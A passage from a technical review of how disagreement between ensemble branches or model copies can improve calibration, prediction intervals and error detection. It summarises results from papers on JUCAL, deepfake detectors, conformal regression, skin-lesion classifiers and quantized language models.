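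They fitted the constants on the same validation data (5,000 to 112,000 labelled texts) and tested them on separate data. They mainly compared the results with those from the uncalibrated average and from a temperature fitted after pooling. The table gives NLL for the networks trained on the full data.

| Task (number of classes) | Five networks, temperature | Five networks, JUCAL | Fifty networks, temperature | Fifty networks, JUCAL |
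|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, encyclopedia entries (14) | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| AG News, news articles (4) | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SetFit, sentence pairs (3) | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweets, sentiment (3) | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| SST-2, film reviews (2) | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| IMDB, film reviews (2) | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

With five networks, JUCAL reduced NLL by 1–17% compared with the fitted temperature. For the networks trained on a tenth of the data, the reduction was 1–9%. With fifty of those networks, JUCAL lowered NLL by 12% on DBpedia, left it unchanged on the tweets and raised it very slightly on IMDB. Heiss and colleagues quote a reduction of up to 30% for five networks, but the largest in their tables is about 25%, relative to an uncalibrated ensemble.

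JUCAL also changed which inputs received the most confidence. One way to measure this is to let the model withhold its least confident answers and average the error rate on the rest over every possible share withheld. On SetFit with five networks, JUCAL cut this average from 10.9% to 7.6%, while the temperature left it unchanged. On IMDB, JUCAL left it at 1.4%. Some of the SetFit improvement may come from corrected answers rather than better ranking, because JUCAL can change answers when there are three classes.

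On SetFit, the model had to list 2.24 classes to include the true one 99% of the time, down from 2.66. On the smaller version of DBpedia, where the target was 99.9%, the five-network list grew from 1.43 classes to 1.45.

Some of these gains probably come from c₁ rather than from the weight on disagreement, c₂. Heiss and colleagues also tested temperature scaling each network before averaging, which corresponds to leaving c₂ at 1. This method came second to JUCAL overall on the main measures and improved the ranking of inputs. But it was among the worst on expected calibration error (ECE), as expected, because averaging calibrated networks makes their predictions underconfident. JUCAL's ECE was as good or better in all 24 text experiments.

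The researchers got broadly similar results with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of small greyscale images. For the text ensembles, fitting the constants took between two seconds and 13 minutes on an ordinary processor. On five of the twelve text datasets, five networks with JUCAL had a lower NLL than fifty networks with a temperature. Using five networks instead of fifty would reduce the computation needed for each prediction.

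### Pairs of branches and unfamiliar inputs

Heiss and colleagues tested ensembles of five and fifty networks but not pairs, and a pair gives a much less reliable measure of disagreement. If separately trained networks give normally distributed logits for an input, the spread of two networks will be less than a tenth of the true standard deviation about 11% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for five networks. A larger c₂ hardly helps in these cases because it multiplies a distance that is already close to zero. JUCAL's gains with five networks may therefore not carry over to two.

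The held-out data and test data also came from the same source in each experiment. Heiss and colleagues illustrate unfamiliar inputs only with artificial examples in one or two dimensions, where JUCAL widens the region of low confidence as the distance from the training data grows. These examples show that the formula can behave sensibly, but they don't test whether constants fitted on familiar data suit real unfamiliar inputs.

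The artificial examples depend on how networks extrapolate. Far from the training data, logits often keep growing roughly linearly. Suppose that at a distance *x* from the boundary between two classes, one branch has a logit difference of *x* and the other 2*x*. The branches disagree more in logits as *x* grows, but both probabilities approach 1, so the difference between the probabilities eventually shrinks toward zero. The average probability rises from 0.81 at *x* = 1 to nearly 1 at *x* = 5.

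JUCAL can reverse this if c₂ is large enough. The mean logit difference is 1.5*x* and half the distance between the branches is 0.5*x*, so a c₂ above 3 pushes one branch across the boundary. With c₂ = 4, confidence is 0.67 at *x* = 1 and falls to 0.54 at *x* = 5. With c₂ = 2, neither branch crosses the boundary and confidence still approaches 1 as *x* grows.

It may be hard to tell which value of c₂ is right from inputs similar to the training data. When the branches have logit differences of 1.9 and 2.1, for example, raising c₂ from 1 to 4 lowers confidence only from 0.88 to 0.87. If most held-out inputs are like this, many values of c₂ fit them almost equally well but give very different confidence on inputs far from the training data.

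### Training uncertainty to match disagreement

A developer can also build the effect of disagreement into training instead of fitting it afterwards. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (Farooq, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a three-branch detector of manipulated faces. One branch uses features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Another checks whether facial attributes, such as a smile and the muscle that produces it, are consistent. The third detects unusual relationships among those attributes and low-level features such as image noise.

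Each branch produces a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class, real or fake. The detector adds up the branches' evidence, with learned weights, and calculates

probability of a class = (evidence for it + 1) / (total evidence + 2)

uncertainty u = 2 / (total evidence + 2)

With 18 units of evidence, all for "fake", the probability of "fake" is 0.95 and the uncertainty *u* is 0.10. But adding evidence lowers *u* even when the evidence conflicts. With 10 units for "fake" and 10 for "real", the probability of "fake" is 0.5, but *u* is only 0.09.

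To correct this, Farooq and colleagues calculate a disagreement score *D* by taking 1 minus the cosine similarity of two branches' probabilities and averaging over all pairs of branches. It is 0 for identical predictions and close to 1 for confident, opposite ones. They then add this term to the training loss:

−D log u − (1 − D) log(1 − u)

For any given *D*, the term is smallest when *u* equals *D*. The researchers treat *D* as a fixed target when they update the network, so that training fits the uncertainty to the disagreement and doesn't push the branches into artificial agreement.

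The uncertainty *u* caps the detector's confidence at 1 − *u*/2, because every class starts with one unit, which leaves the less likely class a probability of at least *u*/2. A pair of branches at 0.9 and 0.5 has *D* = 0.22, so meeting the target would cap confidence at 0.89. In two of the paper's examples, both fake faces, the CLIP branch put the probability of "fake" at 0.77 and 0.86, while another branch put it at 0.31 and 0.37. The uncertainty was about 0.49, which caps confidence at about 0.75. The detector was right both times, so moderation lowered its confidence in correct answers.

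Farooq and colleagues trained the detector on one collection of videos and tested it on five others, and it had the lowest ECE on four. On Celeb-DF-v2, a collection of celebrity face swaps, its ECE was 1.4%, against 2.9% for the best competing detector. The comparison used the competitors' original softmax confidence, so it doesn't show whether recalibrating them would have removed the difference.

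The ablation, which removes or adds parts of the system to measure their effects, does not make clear how much the disagreement term contributes. The paper's text reports that removing the term from the full detector multiplied its ECE by 3.9, but the accompanying table has no row for that version. The only step in the table that adds just this term lowers ECE from 6.4% to 5.1%, but it lists the CLIP branch as the only active one, so there is no second branch to disagree with.

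The disagreement term also does not depend on the correct label. If all the branches confidently classify a fake face as real, *D* is close to zero and the term pushes the uncertainty down. The same happens if every branch gives both classes a probability of 0.5, because their predictions are identical. Other parts of the loss use the labels and can counteract this during training. Once deployed, the detector has no labels, and its uncertainty depends on the evidence it learned to produce.

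### Widening prediction intervals

A model that predicts a number, such as a rent, can also give a wider range when its branches disagree. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to choose intervals that contain the true value a set share of the time. The branches receive different kinds of information about the same case, such as a flat's listed attributes, its description and its photographs. The standard deviation *d* of their predictions measures their disagreement.

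A base model first supplies an interval from *l* to *u*, which need not be well calibrated. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate a scale for each case, √(1 + γd²), where γ sets the weight of disagreement.
2. For each held-out case, measure how far the true value lies outside the base interval, counting zero if it is inside, and divide by the scale.
3. For a 95% target, sort the *n* results and take the one at position 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
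4. For a new case, extend the base interval at both ends by *q* times the scale.

Azizi gives an example with the logarithm of rent, where the base interval runs from 7.40 to 7.80. Without scaling, the extension calculated from the held-out errors is 0.25 at each end, for a total width of 0.90. With γ = 8, *q* is 0.20. If the branches agree exactly, the scale is 1 and the width falls to 0.80. If *d* is 0.45, the scale is 1.62 and the width rises to 1.05.

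The intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average, provided that the new case and the held-out cases come from the same source and the developer fixes γ beforehand. This is because, before anyone sees the outcomes, the new case's scaled error is as likely as any held-out one to occupy a given position in the sorted list. The same is true for any positive scale, even one based on random numbers, so the guarantee is not evidence that disagreement is informative. Only narrower intervals or more even coverage can provide that evidence.

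Azizi tested scaling conformal intervals by disagreement on four datasets, with three base models and five random splits of each dataset. In the 60 comparisons with ordinary conformal intervals, scaling made the average interval narrower 39 times and wider 8 times. The other 13 were exact ties, which occur when tuning sets γ to zero. Average coverage was 94.9% with either method.

The intervals narrowed only slightly. Those for Swiss rents, with three branches, narrowed by 3.5% on average, and those for ages in face photographs narrowed by 0.4%. In the two datasets with only two branches, intervals for the appeal of pet photographs narrowed by 1.7%, while those for the prices of second-hand goods stayed the same on average, with six comparisons better, six worse and three tied.

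Scaling made coverage more even. Among the third of cases with the most disagreement, ordinary intervals contained the true value 92.3% of the time and scaled ones 93.7%. Calibrating separately for cases with low, medium and high disagreement raised this to 94.8%, but widened the intervals for the cases with high disagreement. These results suggest that disagreement identifies harder cases, although the effect is modest.

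Azizi also replaced disagreement with a small model that learned to predict the size of the error from all the inputs. That widened the intervals in 47 of the 60 comparisons. Azizi cautions that this model was unstable, so the result doesn't rule out better ways to learn a scale.

The amount of labelled data limits how precisely a developer can set the weight. In Azizi's simulations, tuning γ began to help only with 200 to 400 labelled cases. With fewer than about 100, ignoring disagreement or fixing γ at 1 in advance worked better. Fixing γ at 1 made intervals about a fifth wider when disagreement carried no information.

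If both branches make the same error, *d* is zero and the interval is as narrow as the method allows. Suppose both predict 7.6 for a flat whose true value is 8.5. The interval in the example above runs from 7.20 to 8.00, which excludes the true value. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the overall share of misses but not where they fall. Losing a branch can cause the same problem, because the formula also gives *d* = 0 when only one prediction is available.

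In a separate experiment without disagreement scaling, Azizi showed that held-out errors can badly mislead when conditions change. Removing the photographs from the age data reduced coverage from about 95% to 76%. Recalibrating on cases without photographs restored it to 95% but made the intervals more than twice as wide.

### Consulting a second branch only under set conditions

A gate ignores most disagreements and lets the second branch affect the prediction only under certain conditions. Tang and Zhao (2026), in *T-DuMpRa*, use one to classify photographs of skin lesions. Their first branch is an ordinary classifier. The second compares the photograph's features with stored examples, each an average of similar training images, and turns the similarities into probabilities. The gate opens only if all five of these conditions hold:

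- The classifier's confidence is below a threshold.
- The second branch's confidence is above another threshold.
- The second branch's top class has a clear lead over its runner-up.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions is large enough.
- The two branches give different answers.

When the gate opens, the output is a weighted average of the two predictions. Otherwise, it is the classifier's prediction alone. Tang and Zhao choose the confidence thresholds and the required lead on validation data. The second branch has to run on every photograph because the gate uses its prediction to check the conditions.

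Unlike moderation, which is meant to catch confident mistakes, this design can't correct them. If the classifier gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the gate stays shut however strongly the second branch disagrees. This protects confident answers from a poor second branch.

Even when the gate is open, the second branch has little influence by default, because the classifier gets 90% of the weight. The second branch can overturn the classifier's answer only if it favours another answer by more than nine times the classifier's lead. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier gives a harmless growth 0.48 and a skin cancer 0.47. If the second branch gave the cancer 0.90 and the harmless growth 0.05, the weighted average would favour the cancer by 0.51 to 0.44. In another example, the probability of melanoma rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The default weight could raise it to at most 0.46,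 so that example must use a different setting.

The ablation on HAM10000, a set of lesion photographs in seven classes, separates the gate from the other changes:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.7% | 7.6% |
| Classifier with second branch and gate | 88.8% | 7.8% |
| Classifier with an extra training loss | 89.5% | 6.7% |
| Extra loss, improved second branch, fixed average | 89.7% | 5.8% |
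| Extra loss, improved second branch, gate | 90.2% | 6.2% |

The extra loss trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class. Without a second branch, this loss alone produced more than half of the total accuracy gain. Adding the second branch and gate to the original classifier barely helped. In the full system, replacing a fixed average with the gate raised accuracy by half a point but raised ECE by 0.3 points. The ECE increase is about as large as the variation between training runs in Tang and Zhao's main experiments, so it is weak evidence that the gate harms calibration, and it doesn't show that the gate improves it.

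When both branches give the same wrong answer, the last condition fails, so the gate stays shut and the classifier's confidence in that answer doesn't change. When they give different wrong answers, the gate can open and replace one wrong answer with another.

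## Building two branches whose disagreement carries information

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that both branches share, and how often they share one depends largely on what else they have in common.

| Construction | What the branches share | What differs | Errors that disagreement tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with separate random starts | Training data, design, input | Starting weights, order of examples | Those caused by wrong labels or gaps in the data |
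| Two heads on one trunk | All of the above and the trunk's features | Last layer or layers | Those caused by anything the trunk fails to register |
| Subnetworks inside one network | Some or most of the weights | A few extra weights, or separate slices of the network | Those that arise in the shared weights |
| Branches with different inputs | The labels, and often the design | The evidence | Those caused by wrong labels |
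| Branches with different objectives | The input | The labels or the loss | Those caused by missing information in the input |
| Fine-tuned copies of one model | Everything learned in pretraining | Small changes made afterwards | Those inherited from pretraining |

Gillis and Trappenberg find the strongest uncertainty estimates only among methods whose members differ throughout the network and can settle on distinct solutions.

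### Separate random starts or separate data

Training normally starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Their predictions tend to differ most on inputs where the training data don't determine the answer. A deep ensemble relies only on these differences.

A developer can also train each branch on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical segmentation, where a network labels every point of a scan. It compared an ensemble of five networks trained on all the data from different random starts with an ensemble of five that each left out a different fifth of the data. Segmentation accuracy was about the same, but the ensemble trained on all the data was better calibrated on all three datasets, with average calibration errors of 16.7%, 18.3%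 and 17.9%, against 19.3%, 19.6% and 19.9%. It was also slightly better at identifying badly segmented scans.

Networks trained on different subsets of the data disagree partly because each lacks examples that others saw, even where the full data would settle the answer. But on two of the three datasets, their uncertainty matched the disagreement among human raters better than that of networks trained on all the data. The distinction matters when reading the literature because seven of the 14 segmentation studies that Kirscher and colleagues reviewed used data subsets but called the result a deep ensemble.

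### Two heads on one trunk

Two heads on a shared trunk receive the same features, so they can disagree only about what those features imply. If the trunk produces identical features for a photograph of a wolf and one of a dog, neither head can distinguish the two.

Even that disagreement nearly disappears if the trunk is fixed and each head is a single layer trained on the same data. The training loss then has only one minimum, so different random starts lead to almost the same head. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports negligible diversity between two such heads, so for a useful comparison it had to use heads trained on different halves of ImageNet. It reports much more diversity between a fine-tuned classifier and a zero-shot one, which uses no labelled examples of the task, although both had the same trunk. Heads can therefore differ usefully if their training differs,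 for example by training them to disagree on unfamiliar data.

Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, express the limit of a shared trunk as an identity:

epistemic uncertainty = part due to different trunks + part due to different uses of the same trunk

Branches that share a trunk cannot show the disagreement that would come from using different trunks. Şuteu and Şerban expected such branches to stay well calibrated on blurred or noisy versions of familiar images, which the trunk still represents, but to be poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

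Their results with a pretrained image model broadly fit this prediction. On the most heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, four branches with a shared trunk had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.7%, compared with 9.6% for a single model without recalibration. But the branches were slightly worse than the single model at separating ImageNet pictures from similar-looking unfamiliar ones (AUROC of 0.780 compared with 0.790).

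### Subnetworks inside one network

BatchEnsemble gives every branch the same large weight matrix but lets each branch rescale its rows and columns. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the branches share a million weights and each adds only 2,000 of its own. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10 and on heavily corrupted versions of the same images:

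| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Jensen-Shannon divergence | ECE, corrupted | Divergence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | – | 32.3% | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 0.002 | 30.8% | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 0.022 | 25.1% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 0.037 | 20.6% | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble's branches disagreed roughly a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's, and its calibration was close to the single network's. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its branches had almost identical weights and almost never gave different answers.

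The result may not apply to larger networks. Zamyatin and colleagues used an 18-layer network trained for 75 passes through the data, while BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250–375 passes. In figures that Şuteu and Şerban collected for CIFAR-100, a wide network using BatchEnsemble had an accuracy of 82.3% and an ECE of 13.0%, compared with 80.3% and 15.6% for a single wide network.

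MIMO (multi-input multi-output) takes several images at once and gives an answer for each. The images differ during training, which encourages the network to form separate pathways. To classify an image after training, the developer enters it in every slot and averages the answers. In the same CIFAR-100 figures, MIMO cut the wide network's ECE from 15.6% to 2.8% without changing its accuracy much. For ResNet-50, a narrower network, it cut ECE only from 8.9% to 7.9%. One likely reason is that a wider network has more room for separate pathways.

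Branches can share more weights after training than during it. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) describes subnetworks that keep different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. The researchers trained the subnetworks separately and then merged many of their other layers. After merging, the ECE was still 1% and the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs was still 0.863, so the differences formed in training remained.

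### Different inputs, methods and model families

Disagreement between branches that receive different inputs can reveal problems that two copies of one network would share. In Burenko and Vetrov's video experiments, a blurred picture could mislead the image network but not the audio network. Disagreement may also mean only that one input contains little information about the answer, as when a clip is nearly silent.

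Using a different training method or a model from another company is a less reliable way to get informative disagreement. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) notes that attempts to build diverse ensembles were hindered because many high-performing methods produce similar predictions. Two networks can have very different weights and still give the same answers.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found the same with language models. Google's Gemma and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had more similar errors than any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes. The researchers also replaced the larger Qwen judge with systems in which one model checked the work of others. The system whose errors least resembled the judge's (error consistency 0.34) gained 10.0 points, while the most similar one (0.65) gained 3.0.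 With only six systems, this is weak evidence of a general relationship, but it suggests comparing models' actual errors before pairing them.

### Fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model

Many developers fine-tune a pretrained model on their own task. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three main reasons why two fine-tuned copies of a language model such as BERT differ: the random starting weights of the new last layer, the order of the examples, and dropout. The copies' other weights start out identical and usually change little, so the copies make similar predictions. Quantized copies, which store one model's weights less precisely, don't even differ in training.

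Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, tested how close such copies remain by moving in small steps from one copy's weights to another's and measuring accuracy along the way. Accuracy never dropped much, so the copies lay in the same "basin", a connected region of good solutions. Networks trained from separate random starts usually lie in different basins.

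Ensembles of five copies of one pretrained network were less accurate than ensembles of five separately pretrained networks, by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on SUN-397, a collection of scene images. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) likewise reports that separate pretraining produces better ensembles when labelled data are scarce. But pretraining a large model twice takes far more compute than fine-tuning it twice.

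Training the copies more aggressively doesn't close the gap with separate pretraining. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues used higher learning rates or longer training to push the copies out of the basin, the copies lost some of the benefit of pretraining and their ensemble got worse. Exploring the basin more thoroughly worked better. They fine-tuned one copy, then trained several others separately, starting from its weights. This raised the ensemble's accuracy on SUN-397 from 62.2% to 64.2%, close to the 64.7% from separate pretraining. The accuracy gain doesn't show how well the copies' disagreement identifies errors.

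A method that needs fewer resources also stays close to the pretrained model. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each. They keep the directions fixed and train separate strengths for each branch, starting from values that differ by about 1%. They report results comparable to those of an ensemble of full models. But all branches share the directions learned in pretraining, so a distinction that none of those directions captures will be missing from every branch.

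### Forcing branches apart

A developer can reward disagreement during training by subtracting a multiple of a disagreement score from the loss. Whether this helps depends on another identity:

loss of the pooled prediction = average loss of the branches − diversity

Diversity here is the branches' average loss minus the loss of their averaged probabilities. It is zero when the branches make the same prediction. *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, states that for numerical predictions, an ensemble's error falls only when the gain in diversity exceeds the rise in its members' average error.

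Pushing branches apart can help when they share a mistake, but it does harm when both are confidently right. If two branches both give the right answer a probability of 0.99, each has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.01. If training pushes one of them down to 0.80, their average loss rises to 0.117. Diversity offsets only 0.006 of this, so the pooled loss is 0.111, about eleven times what it was. But if both branches give the right answer a probability of only 0.10, moving one of them to 0.50 cuts the pooled loss from 2.30 to 1.20. A developer can't limit the push to future mistakes without already knowing where they will occur.

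Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement in 574 ensembles of three or four image classifiers. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it harmed 61% and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

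The reward harmed large networks more because most of their predictions were already confident and correct. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly answered most of the inputs where the reward increased disagreement. This is also a problem for moderation, because disagreement on correct answers makes disagreement a weaker sign of error.

The reward could still improve ensembles that predict numbers, even when their networks were large, and it did less harm to classifiers trained to avoid extreme confidence. Abe and colleagues studied only rewards based on the branches' predictions, not on their weights or features. A later study of image generators, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), similarly found that increasing diversity alone did not improve the ensemble.

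### Setting an intermediate level of diversity

Şuteu and Şerban control diversity through the features each branch uses. Their branches share nearly all weights, but each branch multiplies every shared feature by its own "importance", a number between 0 and 1. An extra term in the training loss pushes the branches' importances apart, and a temperature sets how strongly. This temperature is unrelated to the one that corrects confidence in temperature scaling.

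If two branches give a feature importances of 0.8 and 0.4, dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 and applying softmax gives the branches shares of 0.98 and 0.02. A temperature of 1 gives shares of 0.60 and 0.40. The push towards leaving the feature to one branch is about 50 times stronger at the lower temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, each feature tends to end up with a single branch, while at very high temperatures the push disappears.

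Şuteu and Şerban varied the temperature for three networks on CIFAR-100. For each network, the best balance of accuracy and calibration came at an intermediate level of diversity. The table gives their results with four branches and a temperature of 0.1, next to figures from earlier work for single networks and deep ensembles.

| Network | Single network: accuracy, ECE | Deep ensemble: accuracy, ECE | Shared trunk: accuracy, ECE |
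|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.1%, 9.3% | 78.2%, 1.8% | 77.8%, 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3%, 8.9% | 80.9%, 2.6% | 80.8%, 1.6% |
| WideResNet | 80.3%, 15.6% | 82.5%, 22.9% | 84.4%, 5.1% |

The 22.9% for the deep ensemble is hard to believe. When Şuteu and Şerban ran such an ensemble themselves, its ECE was only 5.6% on mildly corrupted images, which should be harder than clean ones. Their own method had an ECE of 5.4% on the same images. The best level of diversity isn't very sharply defined. With ResNet-50, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 left accuracy at 80.8% and raised ECE from 1.6% to 2.2%.

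These results are compatible with the harm that Abe and colleagues found. Branches that use different features can still agree on an easy image, whereas a reward for different predictions penalises that agreement. The balance between diversity and the quality of each branch still matters, as a comparison with Packed Ensembles shows. That method divides a network into separate slices that share no weights. Both methods used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with the temperature for the shared trunk fixed at 0.5:

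| Branches | Shared trunk: accuracy, ECE | Separate slices: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.5%, 4.7% | 80.6%, 3.5% |
| 4 | 80.8%, 2.2% | 81.2%, 1.9% |
| 8 | 81.5%, 1.7% | 79.5%, 4.3% |
| 16 | 81.6%, 1.6% | 74.9%, 11.9% |

With two branches, separate slices did better on both measures. With 16, the slices were so thin that their ordinary classifications became much worse, but they still disagreed usefully on unfamiliar images. The AUROC for recognising those images was 0.842, compared with 0.829 for two branches.

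### A network with two specialised halves

*Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialisation* (Rajagopalan, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-branch network inspired by the idea that the left half of the brain concentrates on detail and the right half on the whole. The researchers trained one branch on the 100 fine classes in CIFAR-100, such as "seal", and the other on the dataset's 20 broader groups. They then froze both branches and trained new output layers on the combined features.

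They compared this design with a single network, a two-branch network without specialisation, and an ordinary ensemble of two networks that had each learned both sets of labels. The table gives accuracy for two types of network, ResNet and VGG.

| Design | ResNet, fine | ResNet, broad | VGG, fine | VGG, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 67.81% | 78.25% | 53.13% | 66.86% |
| Two branches, unspecialised | 68.80% | 78.82% | 53.05% | 66.42% |
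| Two branches, specialised | 71.35% | 80.71% | 56.09% | 71.57% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 72.15% | 81.80% | 57.81% | 70.68% |

Adding a second branch without specialisation made little difference, while specialisation added 2–5 points. But the ordinary ensemble beat the specialised branches in three of the four comparisons. Its members were individually stronger because learning both sets of labels usually helped each network.

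Some of the gain over the unspecialised design may come from separate training rather than specialisation, because Rajagopalan and colleagues trained the specialised branches separately but the unspecialised ones together. They also measured only accuracy, not whether disagreement between the branches identified errors.

### Locating errors in tumour scans

*DGRNet* (Mohammadi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between four predictions to find uncertain areas in a network's outline of a brain tumour. The paper calls these predictions views, although all four use the same scan and nearly the same weights. Each view rescales and shifts the shared features in its own way and has its own output layer. Another module then uses the radiologist's written report to correct the outline, mainly in the uncertain areas.

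The views can collapse into identical predictions. To prevent this, Mohammadi and colleagues start the output layers with slightly different settings, penalise similarity between views and restrict how training signals pass between parts of the network. They tested different numbers of views and different weights for the diversity penalty. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 100% for a perfect match.

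| Number of views | Dice | Diversity weight | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.9% | 0 | 85.8% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 0.5 | 87.6% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 1 | 87.0% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 5 | 86.4% |

An intermediate diversity weight worked best here too. Going from two views to four added only 0.7 points, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the best number of views is uncertain. The tests also measured the quality of the outlines, not how well disagreement located errors.

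The full system had an AUROC of 0.910 for locating errors across the points of the scans. Its average uncertainty was about 0.018 at wrong points and 0.00008 at right ones. But the uncertainty map combines two measures of disagreement with the entropy of the pooled prediction, which can be high even where all four views agree. Mohammadi and colleagues don't report an AUROC for disagreement alone or for the confidence of a single network. Scans also contain many easy points far from any tumour, and a score can rank those correctly and still help little along the tumour's edge, where most errors occur.

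## Whether disagreement finds errors that confidence misses

Two branches tend to disagree on hard questions, where the first branch's confidence is often already low. Disagreement can therefore predict errors without adding any information to that confidence. Suppose the first branch answers 100 questions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 90 right. The second branch agrees on 80 of them and disagrees on 20. If the first branch is right on 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, its accuracy is 90% in both groups and disagreement adds nothing. If it is right on 76 and 14 instead, its accuracy is 95% where the branches agree and 70% where they disagree, a difference that its confidence doesn't show.

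Researchers test whether disagreement finds errors that confidence misses by comparing the AUROC of the two signals, or by combining them and measuring whether the AUROC rises. Combining them better shows whether a second branch is useful, because a developer already has the first branch's confidence.

### The disagreement rate and the error rate

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the disagreement rate of two image classifiers is usually close to their error rate. The two rates don't have to match. Two networks that each get 30% of inputs wrong would never disagree if they made identical mistakes, and would disagree on 60% of inputs if they never erred on the same one. In the paper's experiments with networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, those that differed only in their starting weights got 33.7% of the test images wrong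 on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. Networks trained on separate data got 34.1% wrong and disagreed on 35.4%. In both cases, a developer could have estimated the error rate to within about three percentage points without test labels.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. Take two classes and a group of inputs for which a share *q* of the runs answer A. Two random runs disagree with probability

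q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Calibration here means that A is the true class for a share *q* of the group, so the true label is in effect the answer of one more training run. A random run is wrong if A is true and it answers B, or if B is true and it answers A, and these probabilities also add up to 2*q*(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.8, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32%.

This condition rules out the mistakes that matter most for moderation, where every run gives the same wrong answer. When all the runs agree, *q* is 1, and calibration requires their answer to be right every time. The equality also holds only for totals. Jiang and colleagues note that on many individual inputs the runs disagree much more or much less often than they err, and that these differences happen to cancel out.

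Even when the disagreement rate equals the error rate, disagreement can be a poor way to find individual errors. With two classes and two equally accurate branches, the disagreement rate is twice the share of inputs that only the first branch gets wrong. If the disagreement and error rates are both 30%, the first branch is wrong alone on 15% of inputs, and both branches are wrong on another 15%. Disagreement then flags half of the first branch's errors. It also flags the 15% of inputs that only the second branch gets wrong, which is about a fifth of the inputs the first branch gets right. As a yes-or-no score for the first branch's errors, disagreement would have an AUROC of 0.64.

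Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the equality between expected disagreement and expected error also holds for a single calibrated network if two answers are drawn at random from its probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a second branch to beat a single calibrated one. The expected disagreement rate is the average of the uncertainty measure U = 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of runs that choose class i. It therefore measures total uncertainty, which includes both epistemic uncertainty and noise in the data.

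Kirsch and Gal also call the argument circular, because checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In Kirsch and Gal's tests with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, both on CIFAR-10 and on a related dataset that includes downscaled ImageNet images. But the error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, which suggests that the pattern Jiang and colleagues observed is more robust than their explanation of it.

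### Two precisions of one language model

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) directly tests disagreement against confidence, using two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each model, a copy with its weights rounded to 8 bits answered the questions, while a second copy, rounded to between 3 and 6 bits, read the same prompt. Many people who run models on their own computers already have copies at several precisions, so this second branch needs no extra training.

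The 8,398 multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The smaller model answered 49.5% correctly and the larger one 67.5%. Khan and T used half of the questions to choose the second copy and the disagreement score, and tested the choice on the other half. For both models, the best second copy was the 6-bit one, the least damaged they tried, and the best disagreement score was one minus the probability that this copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer.

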